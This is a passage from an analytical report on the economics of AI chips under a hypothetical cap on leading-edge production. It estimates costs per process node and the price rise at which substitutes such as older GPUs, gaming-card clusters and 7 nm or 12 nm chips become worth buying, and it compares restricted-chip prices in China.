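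Smaller transistors also have less capacitance, so less charge moves each time they switch. Designers can use this to make a chip faster at the same power or to cut its power at the same speed, according to an article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), which used an automated method to design small AI chips for several nodes, found that the 3 nm version drew the most power because it had the most computing units, but it also did the most work per watt.

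*Exstill* (2026) cites estimates that a move to a newer node reduced energy use by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 for arithmetic, 1.3 to 2.4 for on-chip memory, and less than 2 for wires. Reading external memory over a conventional interface took as much energy as before.

According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, engineers design each chip for one manufacturing process, using the factory's design kit, so moving an existing chip to another process means redesigning it.

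### Khan and Mann's cost model

*AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates what the same hypothetical chip, with 90.7 billion transistors, would cost on each TSMC node from 90 nm to 5 nm. That is how many transistors would fit at 5 nm in the 610 square millimeters of Nvidia's P100, a 16 nm chip with 15.3 billion transistors.

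CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* estimates the foundry's price from the investment behind each wafer of yearly capacity and how much that investment depreciates in a year. Depreciation averages about 25% of TSMC's revenue, so the paper multiplies the yearly depreciation by roughly four to get the wafer price. At 5 nm, the investment is $16,746, the yearly depreciation is $4,235, and the wafer price is $16,988. The prices below are from the same paper. Dividing the wafer price by the price per chip, which is $238 at 5 nm, gives 71.4 chips per wafer.

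| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Reference chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |
| Foundry price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

A 5 nm chip costs $426 in total, including $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing, according to 雷锋网's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020).

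When electricity is added to production costs, AI chips at 5 nm, the leading end of the range, are about 33 times as cost-effective as those at 90 nm, the trailing end. Buteau, in *Compute Is Not a Commodity*, warns against treating this ratio as a constant, since it depends on the reference chip, the power price and how heavily the owner uses the chip. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* gives a more cautious figure of "at least 10 times" over three years of use. It counts everything at 16 nm or below as state of the art, so its figure doesn't describe the disadvantage of a 12 nm or 7 nm chip.

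The gap between recent nodes is much smaller. The foundry price falls by only 28% from 16/12 nm to 5 nm, and the 5 nm chip costs slightly more than the 7 nm one. Electricity widens the gap because chips on older nodes use more power. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, lists power as 61% of the 12 nm level at 7 nm and 43% at 5 nm. The next table applies those ratios to a 5 nm chip that draws 700 watts, like an H100, at the power price used earlier. It keeps the cost of design and packaging at $188 on every node.

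| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | $519 | $421 | $426 |
| Electricity for three years | $4,070 | $2,480 | $1,750 |
| Total | $4,590 | $2,900 | $2,180 |
| Relative to 5 nm | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1 |

On these assumptions, 12 nm costs about twice as much as 5 nm, and 7 nm about a third more.

### Wafer prices then and now

Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, argues that the model's wafer prices are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm. TSMC writes off equipment evenly over five years, so a new 5 nm line loses less than 20% of its value a year, not the 25% the model assumes, and the 90 nm equipment had been fully written off by 2020. Foundries also earn lower margins on new nodes than on old ones, but the model uses the same ratios for all nodes. Jones sells a competing cost model, but the accounting point is sound, and correcting the model for it would make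 new nodes compare better on cost.

The model's wafer prices at 7 nm and 5 nm do fit later reports. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumored launch prices of $10,000 for 7 nm and $16,000 for 5 nm, both within about 7% of the model's. It also lists 3 nm wafers at $18,000–20,000, 2 nm at $30,000 and 1.6 nm at $45,000. A $45,000 wafer would have to hold about 190 of the reference chips, 2.6 times as many as at 5 nm, to keep the foundry price per chip at $238.

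Sources disagree about how much cheaper transistors have become. The cost per transistor falls by 38% from 12 nm to 7 nm in *Defying Moore* and by 30% in Khan and Mann's model. Google's Milind Shah finds that it has not fallen since 28 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* describes the cost as flat through 3 nm and rising at 2 nm. None of these sources finds much saving below 7 nm.

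A cap could raise the price of older wafers, which are cheap partly because the equipment is old. In Khan and Mann's model, a year of 16/12 nm production uses up only 9% of the original investment, compared with 25% for new equipment. If buyers wanted more 12 nm chips than existing lines could make, someone would have to pay for new equipment. At the 25% rate, the reference chip's foundry price would rise from $331 to about $480 if other costs and markup stayed the same, or to about $950 if they rose in proportion, as the model assumes.

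### What production cost leaves out

These differences are tiny compared with what buyers pay. Live in the Future, a little-known technology site, estimates that a working H100 die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, costs $500–550. That is about 2% of the chip's $26,000 price. Memory, packaging and profit account for most of the rest.

Electricity also matters much less when chips are valued at market prices. Over three years, electricity for the 12 nm version of the reference chip would cost about $2,300 more than for the 5 nm version. That difference is more than five times the 5 nm chip's production cost but 9% of an H100's price.

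The bigger problem is that a buyer would need several chips to replace one. At 12 nm, 90.7 billion transistors would need about 3,600 square millimeters, and factories can't print a single die much larger than 830 square millimeters. Each chip would also need its own packaging, memory and network connection, and the model leaves out the memory and network connections.

The cost of bare silicon can be misleading. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) describes a 40 nm chip called Sunrise, built with memory stacked on the processor. The paper estimates that the die costs $11, or 43 cents per trillion operations a second, compared with 66 cents for a rival's 7 nm chip. But those figures imply that it takes about 20 Sunrise chips to match one of the rival's, and the comparison excludes the cost of connecting them.

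The model also holds the chip's design fixed, but real designs have improved greatly. Epoch AI gives launch prices of $5,700 for the P100 and $34,000 for the H100. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the price per billion rose only from about $370 to $425, yet the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. Most of that gain must come from better use of the transistors, such as tensor cores and narrower number formats. A new 12 nm chip could have both, so it would be far better value than a 16 nm chip from 2016.

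### Can a better design make up for an older node?

*Defying Moore* argues that a specialized 12 nm chip can match Nvidia's A100 and H100, which TSMC makes at 7 nm and on a 5 nm-class process. It starts with estimates of what each node offers, relative to 12 nm:

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Transistor cost | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
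| Area | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

A 5 nm wafer costs 2.1 times as much as a 12 nm one here, but 4.3 times as much in Khan and Mann's model. Some of that difference comes from the written-off equipment.

The article then estimates how much faster a chip of the same size would run on a newer node. It divides the running time into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays. Memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the node, so only the other two parts speed up. Ignoring delays, the formula is

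speedup = 1 ÷ (memory share + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic speedup)

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes the arithmetic about 14.5 times faster, through more circuits and a higher clock speed. But if arithmetic takes up only 64% of the time, the whole job runs at most 2.9 times faster, even with a small allowance for delays. The limit is 2.6 times for 5 nm and 2.0 times for 7 nm. In a check against real chips, the method predicted that an A100 would run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as the 12 nm V100, and the measured ratio was 2.1.

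The 64% share is probably too low for training large models. It comes from a hypothetical 3 nm chip, but the formula should use the share on the slower chip, where arithmetic takes longer. Even on an H100, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B. If the share on a 12 nm chip were 90%, a 5 nm chip would be about 5 times as fast as a 12 nm one and 1.8 times as fast as a 7 nm one. Those ratios are upper limits because they ignore power. With 4.5 times as many circuits at 43% of the power each, the 5 nm chip would use almost twice as much power even at the same clock speed.

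The second half of the article describes a 12 nm design called Galileo. It leaves out circuits that AI doesn't need and moves data between its small processors more efficiently than a GPU does. Nobody built the chip, so the article compares simulations of two versions with published and measured results for Nvidia's chips on a set of standard AI tasks.

| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
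|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 40 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Rated power | 200 W | 250 W | 350 W | 350 W |

On average, G7 trains 2.2 times as fast as the A100, and G5 trains 1.1 times as fast as the H100. The improvement comes from higher utilization, since neither version has a much higher peak speed than the chip it is compared with.

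That advantage must be smaller on large language models, because Nvidia's chips already run them at high utilization. DeepSeek's A100s sustained 159 TFLOP/s on a 13-billion-parameter model. A chip 2.2 times as fast would have to sustain 350 TFLOP/s, which is more than G7's peak. The H100 in the comparison is also slower than the version in Nvidia's benchmarks, which sustained about 534 TFLOP/s in BF16, or 54% of its 989 TFLOP/s peak. G5 would need about 90% utilization to match that. In FP8, the faster H100 sustains 822 TFLOP/s, well above G5's 16-bit peak.

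The article's own results support this. G5 is slower than the H100 at training BERT, the task closest to a large language model, because the H100 uses FP8. A 12 nm chip could also use FP8, as the article notes, but the comparison includes no result for such a chip. With 32 GB of memory, G5 would also have the same problems as a gaming card. The study covers training on a single machine, so it leaves out the cost of linking many machines.

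Galileo is good evidence that a modern 12 nm design could beat a general-purpose GPU on tasks that GPUs handle badly. It gives little reason to expect 12 nm chips to match an H100 at training large models. Live in the Future also reports a company's claim to have a competitive 14 nm chip, but there are no independent benchmarks of it yet.

### A rough cost per training operation

The speed ratios let us estimate what an effective FLOP would cost on an H100-like chip made on an older node. An H100 costs $1.17 an hour to own and sustains 822 TFLOP/s in dense FP8 training. We assume that the older-node versions cost as much to make, since the die is a small part of the manufacturing cost, and that they need the same server, network and power. At Nvidia's gross margin of roughly 75%, a $26,000 chip costs $6,500 to make. The table shows the cost of 10¹⁸ effective FLOP at that margin and at two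 lower ones, using the earlier recovery factor of 0.24.

| Process | How many times slower than the H100 | 75% margin | 50% margin | No margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm (H100) | 1 | $0.40 | $0.28 | $0.21 |
| 7 nm, article's estimate | 1.3 | $0.51 | $0.36 | $0.28 |
| 7 nm, 90% arithmetic | 1.8 | $0.71 | $0.50 | $0.39 |
| 12 nm, article's estimate | 2.6 | $1.03 | $0.72 | $0.56 |
| 12 nm, 90% arithmetic | 5 | $1.98 | $1.38 | $1.07 |

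A 7 nm chip sold at cost would be slightly cheaper to train on than an H100 at Nvidia's price, even on the worse estimate. The chipmaker's margin can therefore affect the cost of training more than the step from 7 nm to 5 nm. A 12 nm chip would be more expensive to train on than today's H100 in every case. A GB200, at 24 cents, is cheaper to train on than any of the older-node chips, although Nvidia makes it on a refined version of the H100's process.

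These costs exclude design. Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* cites estimates of $222 million to design a 7 nm chip, $436 million for 5 nm and $650 million for 3 nm. The 7 nm design adds $222 per chip if a million are sold, but $2,220 if only 100,000 are, which is a third of the assumed manufacturing cost. *Defying Moore* allows about 18 months for designing and testing a chip, so in the first year or two of a cap, buyers could choose only from existing older-node designs.

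## The price rise at which each substitute becomes worth buying

At owner's cost, every substitute is more expensive per effective FLOP than a Blackwell rack. How far the price of a Blackwell chip would have to rise to close the gap depends partly on how much of the rack's hourly cost is the chip itself:

| | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price | $37,000 | $43,000 |
| Hourly charge for the chip | $1.01 | $1.18 |
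| All other hourly costs | $0.85 | $1.13 |
| Total | $1.86 | $2.31 |
| FP8 speed on Llama 3.1 405B | 2,129 TFLOP/s | 2,646 TFLOP/s |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ effective FLOP | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| FP8 speed on Llama 3 8B | – | 1,933 TFLOP/s |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ effective FLOP | – | $0.33 |

The chip prices are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, spread over the chip's life with the usual recovery factor of 0.24. The totals are SemiAnalysis' estimates for July 2026. The speed on the 8-billion-parameter model comes from Nvidia's test on eight chips. It allows a fairer comparison with small gaming clusters than the speed on a 405-billion-parameter model would.

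The chip makes up 55% of a GB200's hourly cost and 51% of a GB300's. A substitute that costs twice as much per effective FLOP therefore breaks even once the chip's price rises by about 180–195%.

### The break-even premiums

The next table compares each substitute with a GB200 on a large dense model or a GB300 on a small one, whichever model is closer to what the substitute has trained. All the chips use FP8 except the A100, which has to use BF16. The table uses the same uptime for both chips in each comparison.

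| Substitute | Model | Hourly cost per chip | Useful TFLOP/s | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New H100 | Large | $1.17–1.63 | 822 | $0.40–0.55 | 115–230% |
| A100 already owned | Large | $0.18–0.34 | 156 | $0.31–0.61 | 55–275% |
| Used A100s with cheap networking | Small | $0.36–0.66 | 131 | $0.77–1.40 | 260–630% |
| Server with four RTX 4090s | Small | $0.29–0.33 | 164 | $0.49–0.56 | 95–135% |
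| Cluster of 96 RTX 5090s | Small | $0.31–0.375 | 192 | $0.45–0.54 | 70–125% |
| Cluster of 24,000 RTX 5090s | Large | $0.31–0.375 | 67 | $1.29–1.55 | 790–990% |
| New 7 nm chip | Large | $0.64–1.17 | 457–632 | $0.28–0.71 | 30–350% |
| New 12 nm chip | Large | $0.64–1.17 | 164–316 | $0.56–1.98 | 240–1,300% |

**New H100s.** The low cost is SemiAnalysis' estimate for a very large cloud company. The high cost adds 46 cents an hour for the rise in asking prices for H100 servers since August 2025. At the low cost, a buyer would prefer H100s once the price of a GB200 rose above about $80,000. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5 nm-class process, so a cap might also cover new H100s.

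**A100s.** An owner of A100s pays only to run them, which costs 34 cents an hour, or 18 cents if the space has no other use. Their speed of 156 TFLOP/s assumes 50% utilization. A buyer of used A100s pays $3,400–10,250 per chip for a complete server, the range of prices in China before and after the jump in early 2026. The table adds $550 per chip for a shared network connection and assumes the chips will last three more years. These servers draw less power than Nvidia's own, so running them costs 19 cents an hour. The speed listed for used A100s is what DeepSeek's cluster sustained on a 13-billion-parameter model.

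The prices for the RTX 4090 gaming card are rental rates, so they include the provider's profit margin. The speed of the large cluster of RTX 5090 gaming cards is an estimate.

**Older-node chips.** The low costs assume that the chipmaker sells at cost and that the older process slows the chip as little as *Defying Moore* estimates. The high costs assume Nvidia's current margin and a larger slowdown. They leave out design costs.

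Huawei's Ascend 910C allows a rough check on the 7 nm row. IFP calculates that Nvidia's planned B30A would offer 2.9 times the 910C's peak performance per dollar. At the same prices, a B300 offers about 2.5 times the 910C's, which implies a naive premium of 150%. That is well inside the range, although the calculation includes the B300's FP4 speed, which a training run may not use.

The premiums depend on the GB200's estimated cost. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* used $2.21 an hour in May, compared with $1.86 in July. Using $2.21 lowers the H100's lowest premium from 115% to about 80%.

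### An RTX 5090 against an H100

In the larger cluster described in *Puro-2B*, each RTX 5090 did 192 TFLOP/s of useful work, or 0.69 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At 31 cents an hour, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An H100 at the 39.5% FP8 utilization that Patel and Nishball report does 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. An H200 has the same peak rate, so the table uses the same speed for both.

| | Hourly cost | Effective FLOP per dollar |
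|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, rate in *Puro-2B* | $0.31 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| RTX 5090 with network and cost of capital | $0.375 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100, owned (July 2026) | $1.17 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100, owned (2025 estimate) | $1.42 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100, rented (November) | $2.95 | 0.95 × 10¹⁸ |
| H200, rented (August) | $4.00 | 0.70 × 10¹⁸ |
| H200, rented (November) | $6.88 | 0.41 × 10¹⁸ |

For an owner, usable compute costs about the same on the RTX 5090 and the H100. The RTX 5090 is slightly cheaper on one estimate and slightly more expensive on the other. Adding 1.5 cents for the network and 5 cents for the cost of capital makes it more expensive on both. The H100 also reached its speed on a model with 175 billion parameters, almost 90 times as many as Puro-2B.

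The RTX 5090 costs a third as much as an H200 rented at August's price, or 38% as much with the adjustments. Almost all of the difference comes from the rental market. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H200 costs its owner $1.22 an hour, and a customer who rents one for $4.00 pays more than three times that.

Training a small model costs the same on an RTX 5090 cluster at 37.5 cents per card-hour as on a GB300 at $3.78 an hour. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that a B300, the same chip outside a rack, rented for $7.19 an hour in the US in late November. A small lab that would otherwise rent a B300 has therefore also passed the break-even point, even without a cap, if it can get gaming cards at the Tsinghua team's cost. For a large dense model, the GB300 would have to cost almost $15 an hour before the gaming cards broke even.

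### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. It starts from an H100 at $1.17 an hour, an already-owned A100 at 34 cents and an RTX 5090 in a 96-card cluster at 37.5 cents.

| | New H100 | A100 already owned | 96 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 115% | 275% | 125% |
| All new hardware lasts 3 years, not 5 | 100% | 120% | 120% |
| All new hardware lasts 7 years | 130% | 410% | 125% |
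| Capped chip up 77% of the time, substitute 96% | 55% | 185% | 60% |
| BF16 on every chip, 50% utilization | 110% | 85% | – |
| FP4 on the capped chip | 230% | 450% | – |

If all new hardware lasts longer, buyers of both kinds of chip save in about the same proportion, so the price rise that makes the substitute worth buying changes little. The owner of an A100 has already paid for it and gets no such saving. A GB200 that lasts seven years is much cheaper per hour, so its price has to rise further before the owned A100 is competitive. A cap would probably keep new chips in use for longer, and so increase the price rise needed.

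If an RTX 5090 wore out after three years of constant use while a GB300 lasted five, the gaming-card cluster's premium would rise from 125% to 270%.

The premiums for H100s and gaming cards roughly halve if we compare Reflection AI's average uptime on GB300s with the best uptime results on older hardware. This effect should be mostly temporary. Nobody has published the uptime of a large gaming-card cluster.

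Cheap electricity reduces the RTX 5090 cluster's premium but doesn't remove it, because most of a gaming card's hourly cost is hardware. The premium is 125% at the usual power price, 93% with free electricity and about 155% at twice the usual price. Cheap power therefore helps less than Nvidia's chief executive has suggested. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports his argument that Chinese companies could make do with more low-efficiency chips because the country has abundant green energy.

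An owned A100 is the substitute most sensitive to number format. If a developer has to train in BF16, the GB200 loses its FP8 advantage and the A100's premium falls to 85%. If the A100's space also has no other use, the premium is about −45%, so keeping the A100 is cheaper than buying GB200s even at today's price.

Switching to BF16 matters less when comparing chips that all support FP8, because they all lose speed. In *Puro-2B*, FP8 made the RTX 5090 36% faster, a somewhat smaller gain than the H100's. FP8 seems to reduce quality only slightly. From tests of five model sizes, the Tsinghua team estimates that FP8 training is equivalent to BF16 training with 98% as much compute. Nvidia's *Performance* compares chips in BF16 on GPT OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model, and its speeds imply an H100 premium of about 135%.

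FP4 could help gaming cards as well. *Puro-2B* lists the RTX 5090's FP4 peak at 1,676 TFLOP/s, four times its FP8 peak. The gain is smaller on a data-center Blackwell chip. But only 72% of the team's arithmetic ran in FP8. If all of that moved to FP4 at the same utilization, the card would be at most 1.7 times as fast, and gradient exchange would take up a larger share of each step.

Utilization falls quickly as a gaming cluster grows. The premium is only about 60% with 24 RTX 5090s instead of 96. With 96 cards but without the unsupported changes to Nvidia's software, it would be about 190%.

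Data-center chips lose much less efficiency as clusters grow. In Patel and Nishball's tests with Llama 3 70B, FP8 utilization fell from 38.1% on 64 H100s to 35.5% on 2,048. Nvidia reports that GB300s training DeepSeek-V3 kept 98.5% of their per-chip speed when the cluster grew from 256 to 1,024 chips. A comparison at 96 cards therefore understates the premium a buyer with thousands of cards would face.

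The size of a dense model hardly affects the cost ratio between H100s and Blackwell racks. An effective FLOP costs 1.6 times as much on an H100 for both Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. For gaming cards, however, going from 2 billion to 405 billion parameters raises the premium about eightfold, which moves them from the cheapest class in the table to one of the most expensive.

Every substitute fares worse on large mixture-of-experts models. On DeepSeek-V3, the H100's premium is about 260%, using the latest speed for each chip. That partly reflects newer software on the racks. In March, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reported 1,048 TFLOP/s for the GB200 and 368 for the H100, which gives a premium of 145%.

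No such measurements exist for clusters with slow networks, but DeepSeek's rule for matching bandwidth to computation gives a rough limit of 38 TFLOP/s for an RTX 5090 on the Tsinghua network and 19 TFLOP/s for an A100 on DeepSeek's old network. At those limits, the premiums would be around 1,100% for the RTX 5090 and over 2,000% for the A100, even if memory were not a problem.

For a small mixture-of-experts model, the premium for used A100s is 220–560%, slightly lower than for a dense model. DeepSeek's A100s sustained 76 TFLOP/s each on a 16-billion-parameter model of this type. A GB300 reaches 1,029 TFLOP/s on the similar Qwen3 30B in the August release of Nvidia's *Performance*.

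Either H100s or gaming cards can be the better purchase by a wide margin, depending on model size and rental prices. The same is true of A100s and new chips, depending on number format. Electricity, lifetime and uptime usually change the premium but not which hardware is the better purchase, unless the two options were nearly equal.

### When the substitute's price rises too

All these premiums assume that buyers can get as many substitutes as they want at a fixed price. Economists describe how far that is true with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which quantity grows for each 1% rise in price. With a constant elasticity ε, a substitute's price depends on the quantity Q that buyers want:

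price = old price × (Q ÷ old Q)^(1/ε)

In the RTX 5090 cluster, about 30 of the 37.5 cents an hour pay for the card and its share of the server. Suppose that a cap sends more buyers to this hardware and that the formula applies to those 30 cents. The cluster's break-even premium then becomes:

| Elasticity of supply | Buyers want twice as many | Buyers want four times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply | 125% | 125% |
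| 5 | 165% | 205% |
| 2 | 230% | 380% |
| 1 | 380% | 900% |

A cap would raise the capped chip's price to the cheapest substitute's break-even point, where some buyers would switch. Their purchases would raise the substitute's price, which would let the capped chip's price rise further, until the next substitute became competitive or the remaining buyers decided that compute wasn't worth the price. A plentiful substitute would stop the capped chip's price from rising past the break-even point, but a scarce one would barely slow the rise.

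Old chips are the extreme case of limited supply, since nobody will make more of them. The tripling of A100 server prices in China is enough to raise the break-even price increase for used A100s from 260%, the bottom of their range in the table, to 630%, the top. Prices of professional cards rose almost as much. James reports that the RTX PRO 6000 went from about 50,000 to as much as 130,000 yuan in China in the first half of the year. Some of these increases came from higher memory prices, so they can't be read directly as elasticities.

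Substitutes can also compete with capped chips for parts. IFP points out that a slower AI chip uses some of the same memory, wafers and packaging capacity as a faster one. One scenario in its model of 2026 AI chip exports has China buying 26% of the chips that Nvidia had planned to make. The US then ends up with 4.0 times as much new compute as China if chipmakers can expand production, and 3.3 times as much if they can't. The model covers quantities, not prices, so it can't be used to calculate a break-even point.

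A cap on leading-edge chips could help buyers of 7 nm chips, the substitute that the cap's designers would worry about most. If factories had to make fewer leading-edge chips, memory and packaging lines would have spare capacity. Makers of 7 nm chips could use that capacity and would pay less for memory and packaging.

### How much each class could supply

Epoch AI's figures on quarterly spending and performance per dollar imply that buyers acquired about 4.3 million H100s and H200s from 2023 to 2025. At 822 TFLOP/s each, these chips could do as much dense training as about 1.7 million GB200s. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers acquired GB200s and GB300s with the combined useful speed of about 1.3 million GB200s. At that rate, less than four months of GB200 and GB300 purchases would match the training capacity of all the H100s and H200s.

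| Class | Chips | Useful TFLOP/s each | Equivalent GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s and H200s sold 2023–2025 | 4.3 million | 822 | 1.7 million |
| A100s sold in 2023 | about 190,000 | 156 | 14,000 |
| A million RTX 5090s, small models | 1 million | 192 | 90,000 |
| A million RTX 5090s, large dense model | 1 million | 67 | 31,000 |
| Blackwell racks sold in Q4 2025 | 1.2 million | 2,129–2,646 | 1.3 million |

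The A100 figure leaves out sales from 2020 to 2022, so the real stock is larger. Even ten times the counted number would be equivalent to only 140,000 GB200s.

Most old chips are also already in use. When a developer buys a used H100, someone else loses it, and the world's total compute stays the same. Buying used chips could still undermine a treaty that tries to limit the largest training runs, because one developer could collect chips from many smaller users. It does little to undermine a limit on total compute, unless the seller would otherwise have scrapped the chip.

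Gaming cards would add to the total. A million RTX 5090s, a stockpile within the range that IAPS thought possible for China, would do no more large-model training than 31,000 GB200s, and the cards alone would draw 575 megawatts. Those 31,000 GB200s equal about two days of Blackwell sales at the late-2025 rate, but they are more than five times as many chips as Reflection AI used to train Beam. Such a stockpile could therefore be important to a single developer while having little effect on the market.

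Older factories have the most room to increase AI chip production. IFP estimates that 7 nm lines made up about a third of the advanced chipmaking capacity of the US and its partners in 2025. If a cap exempted these lines, companies could use some of that capacity for AI chips once they had suitable designs.

Production limits can hold this class back, as they have in China. IFP cites estimates that Huawei's 2025 output equaled 40,000–146,000 B300s by peak performance, or 1–4% of American companies' output. Reported yields, the share of chips that work, were 5–20% for Huawei's Ascend chips, compared with 60–80% for Blackwell. Low yields limit quantity more than they raise the price. If one chip in eight worked instead of six in ten, the cost of an H100-size die would rise from roughly $500 to $2,500, still only a tenth of what an H100 sells for.

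### What buyers have paid for restricted chips

US export controls make it possible to see what buyers actually pay for chips they can't freely get. The table gives the premium on complete servers unless it names a chip, compared with American prices from the same source where possible. The yuan prices from September and October are converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by a quote from August.

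| Date | Product in China | Price | Premium over the usual or US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Single A100 | $20,000 | 100% |
| 2025 | B200 racks | – | 50% |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan | about 15% |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 80% |
| June | B300 server | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 100–175% |
| 8 September | B300 server, delivery in 4–8 weeks | 10.3 million yuan | 180% |
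| September | B300 server, in stock | over 15 million yuan | 305% |
| 10 October | B300 server, in stock | over 17 million yuan | 360% |
| Late November | B300 server | $3.0–3.4 million | 400–500% |

The A100 price comes from TechPowerUp's account of what two Shenzhen vendors told Reuters. The B200 premium comes from Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* gives the prices for late 2025 and April, and a US price that rose from $500,000 to $550,000. James gives a lower US price of nearly $400,000 in June, which explains the wide range for that month. The autumn prices come from *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志. For November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports offers of up to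 $3.4 million, and 方 reports $3 million.

Restricted chips do not always sell at a premium. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reports that in 2024, when smuggled chips were plentiful, Chinese customers could get access to banned Nvidia chips for less than American customers paid. Prices rose sharply after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 and Taiwan and Malaysia began investigations. A production cap would also have little effect on price until it was enforced.

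The autumn quotes may exaggerate what buyers actually paid. 财经杂志 describes a broker who spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a sale, in a market full of middlemen and fake customers. In September, a server in stock cost almost 50% more than one due in four to eight weeks. Part of that premium was for certainty of delivery, because sellers often broke their contracts when prices rose. One broker said a seller who had agreed to a price of 7 million yuan could resell at 13 million, pay a 30% penalty and still make more money. The price in China also covers import tax, several layers of brokers and the risk of seizure, which a legal buyer under a cap would not have to pay for.

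Even so, buyers behaved roughly in line with the break-even table. If the chips account for the whole increase in a server's price, the premium per chip was about 130% in April, just above the H100's lowest break-even point. By late November it was about 700%, above the break-even point for every class except large gaming clusters and the worst 12 nm chips. Chinese companies had turned to A100s and gaming cards by June. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen had run out of B300s by late November, which left customers with H200s, H100s and A100s. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. However, many of these buyers wanted the chips for running models, where A100s compete better than in training.

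Rents in China rose much less than purchase prices. In April, The Standard reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract, or about $4.65 per chip-hour. The purchase cost of a $1 million server, spread over its life, is $3.42 per chip-hour before power and premises, so the rent would cover it. At $3 million, the purchase cost would be $10.27 per chip-hour, well above even the US rent of $7.19.

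One explanation is that Chinese companies could rent chips in data centers abroad instead of owning them, at close to the world price, until new US rules took effect on 16 November. After the rules ended this, B300 rents inside China rose by almost 10% within weeks, while US rents fell about 7% from October's level. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) quotes the head of a compute broker as saying that Asian data centers were trying to sell their capacity into the US. A worldwide cap would leave buyers no unrestricted market abroad to rent from, so compute prices could rise further than Chinese rents did before November.
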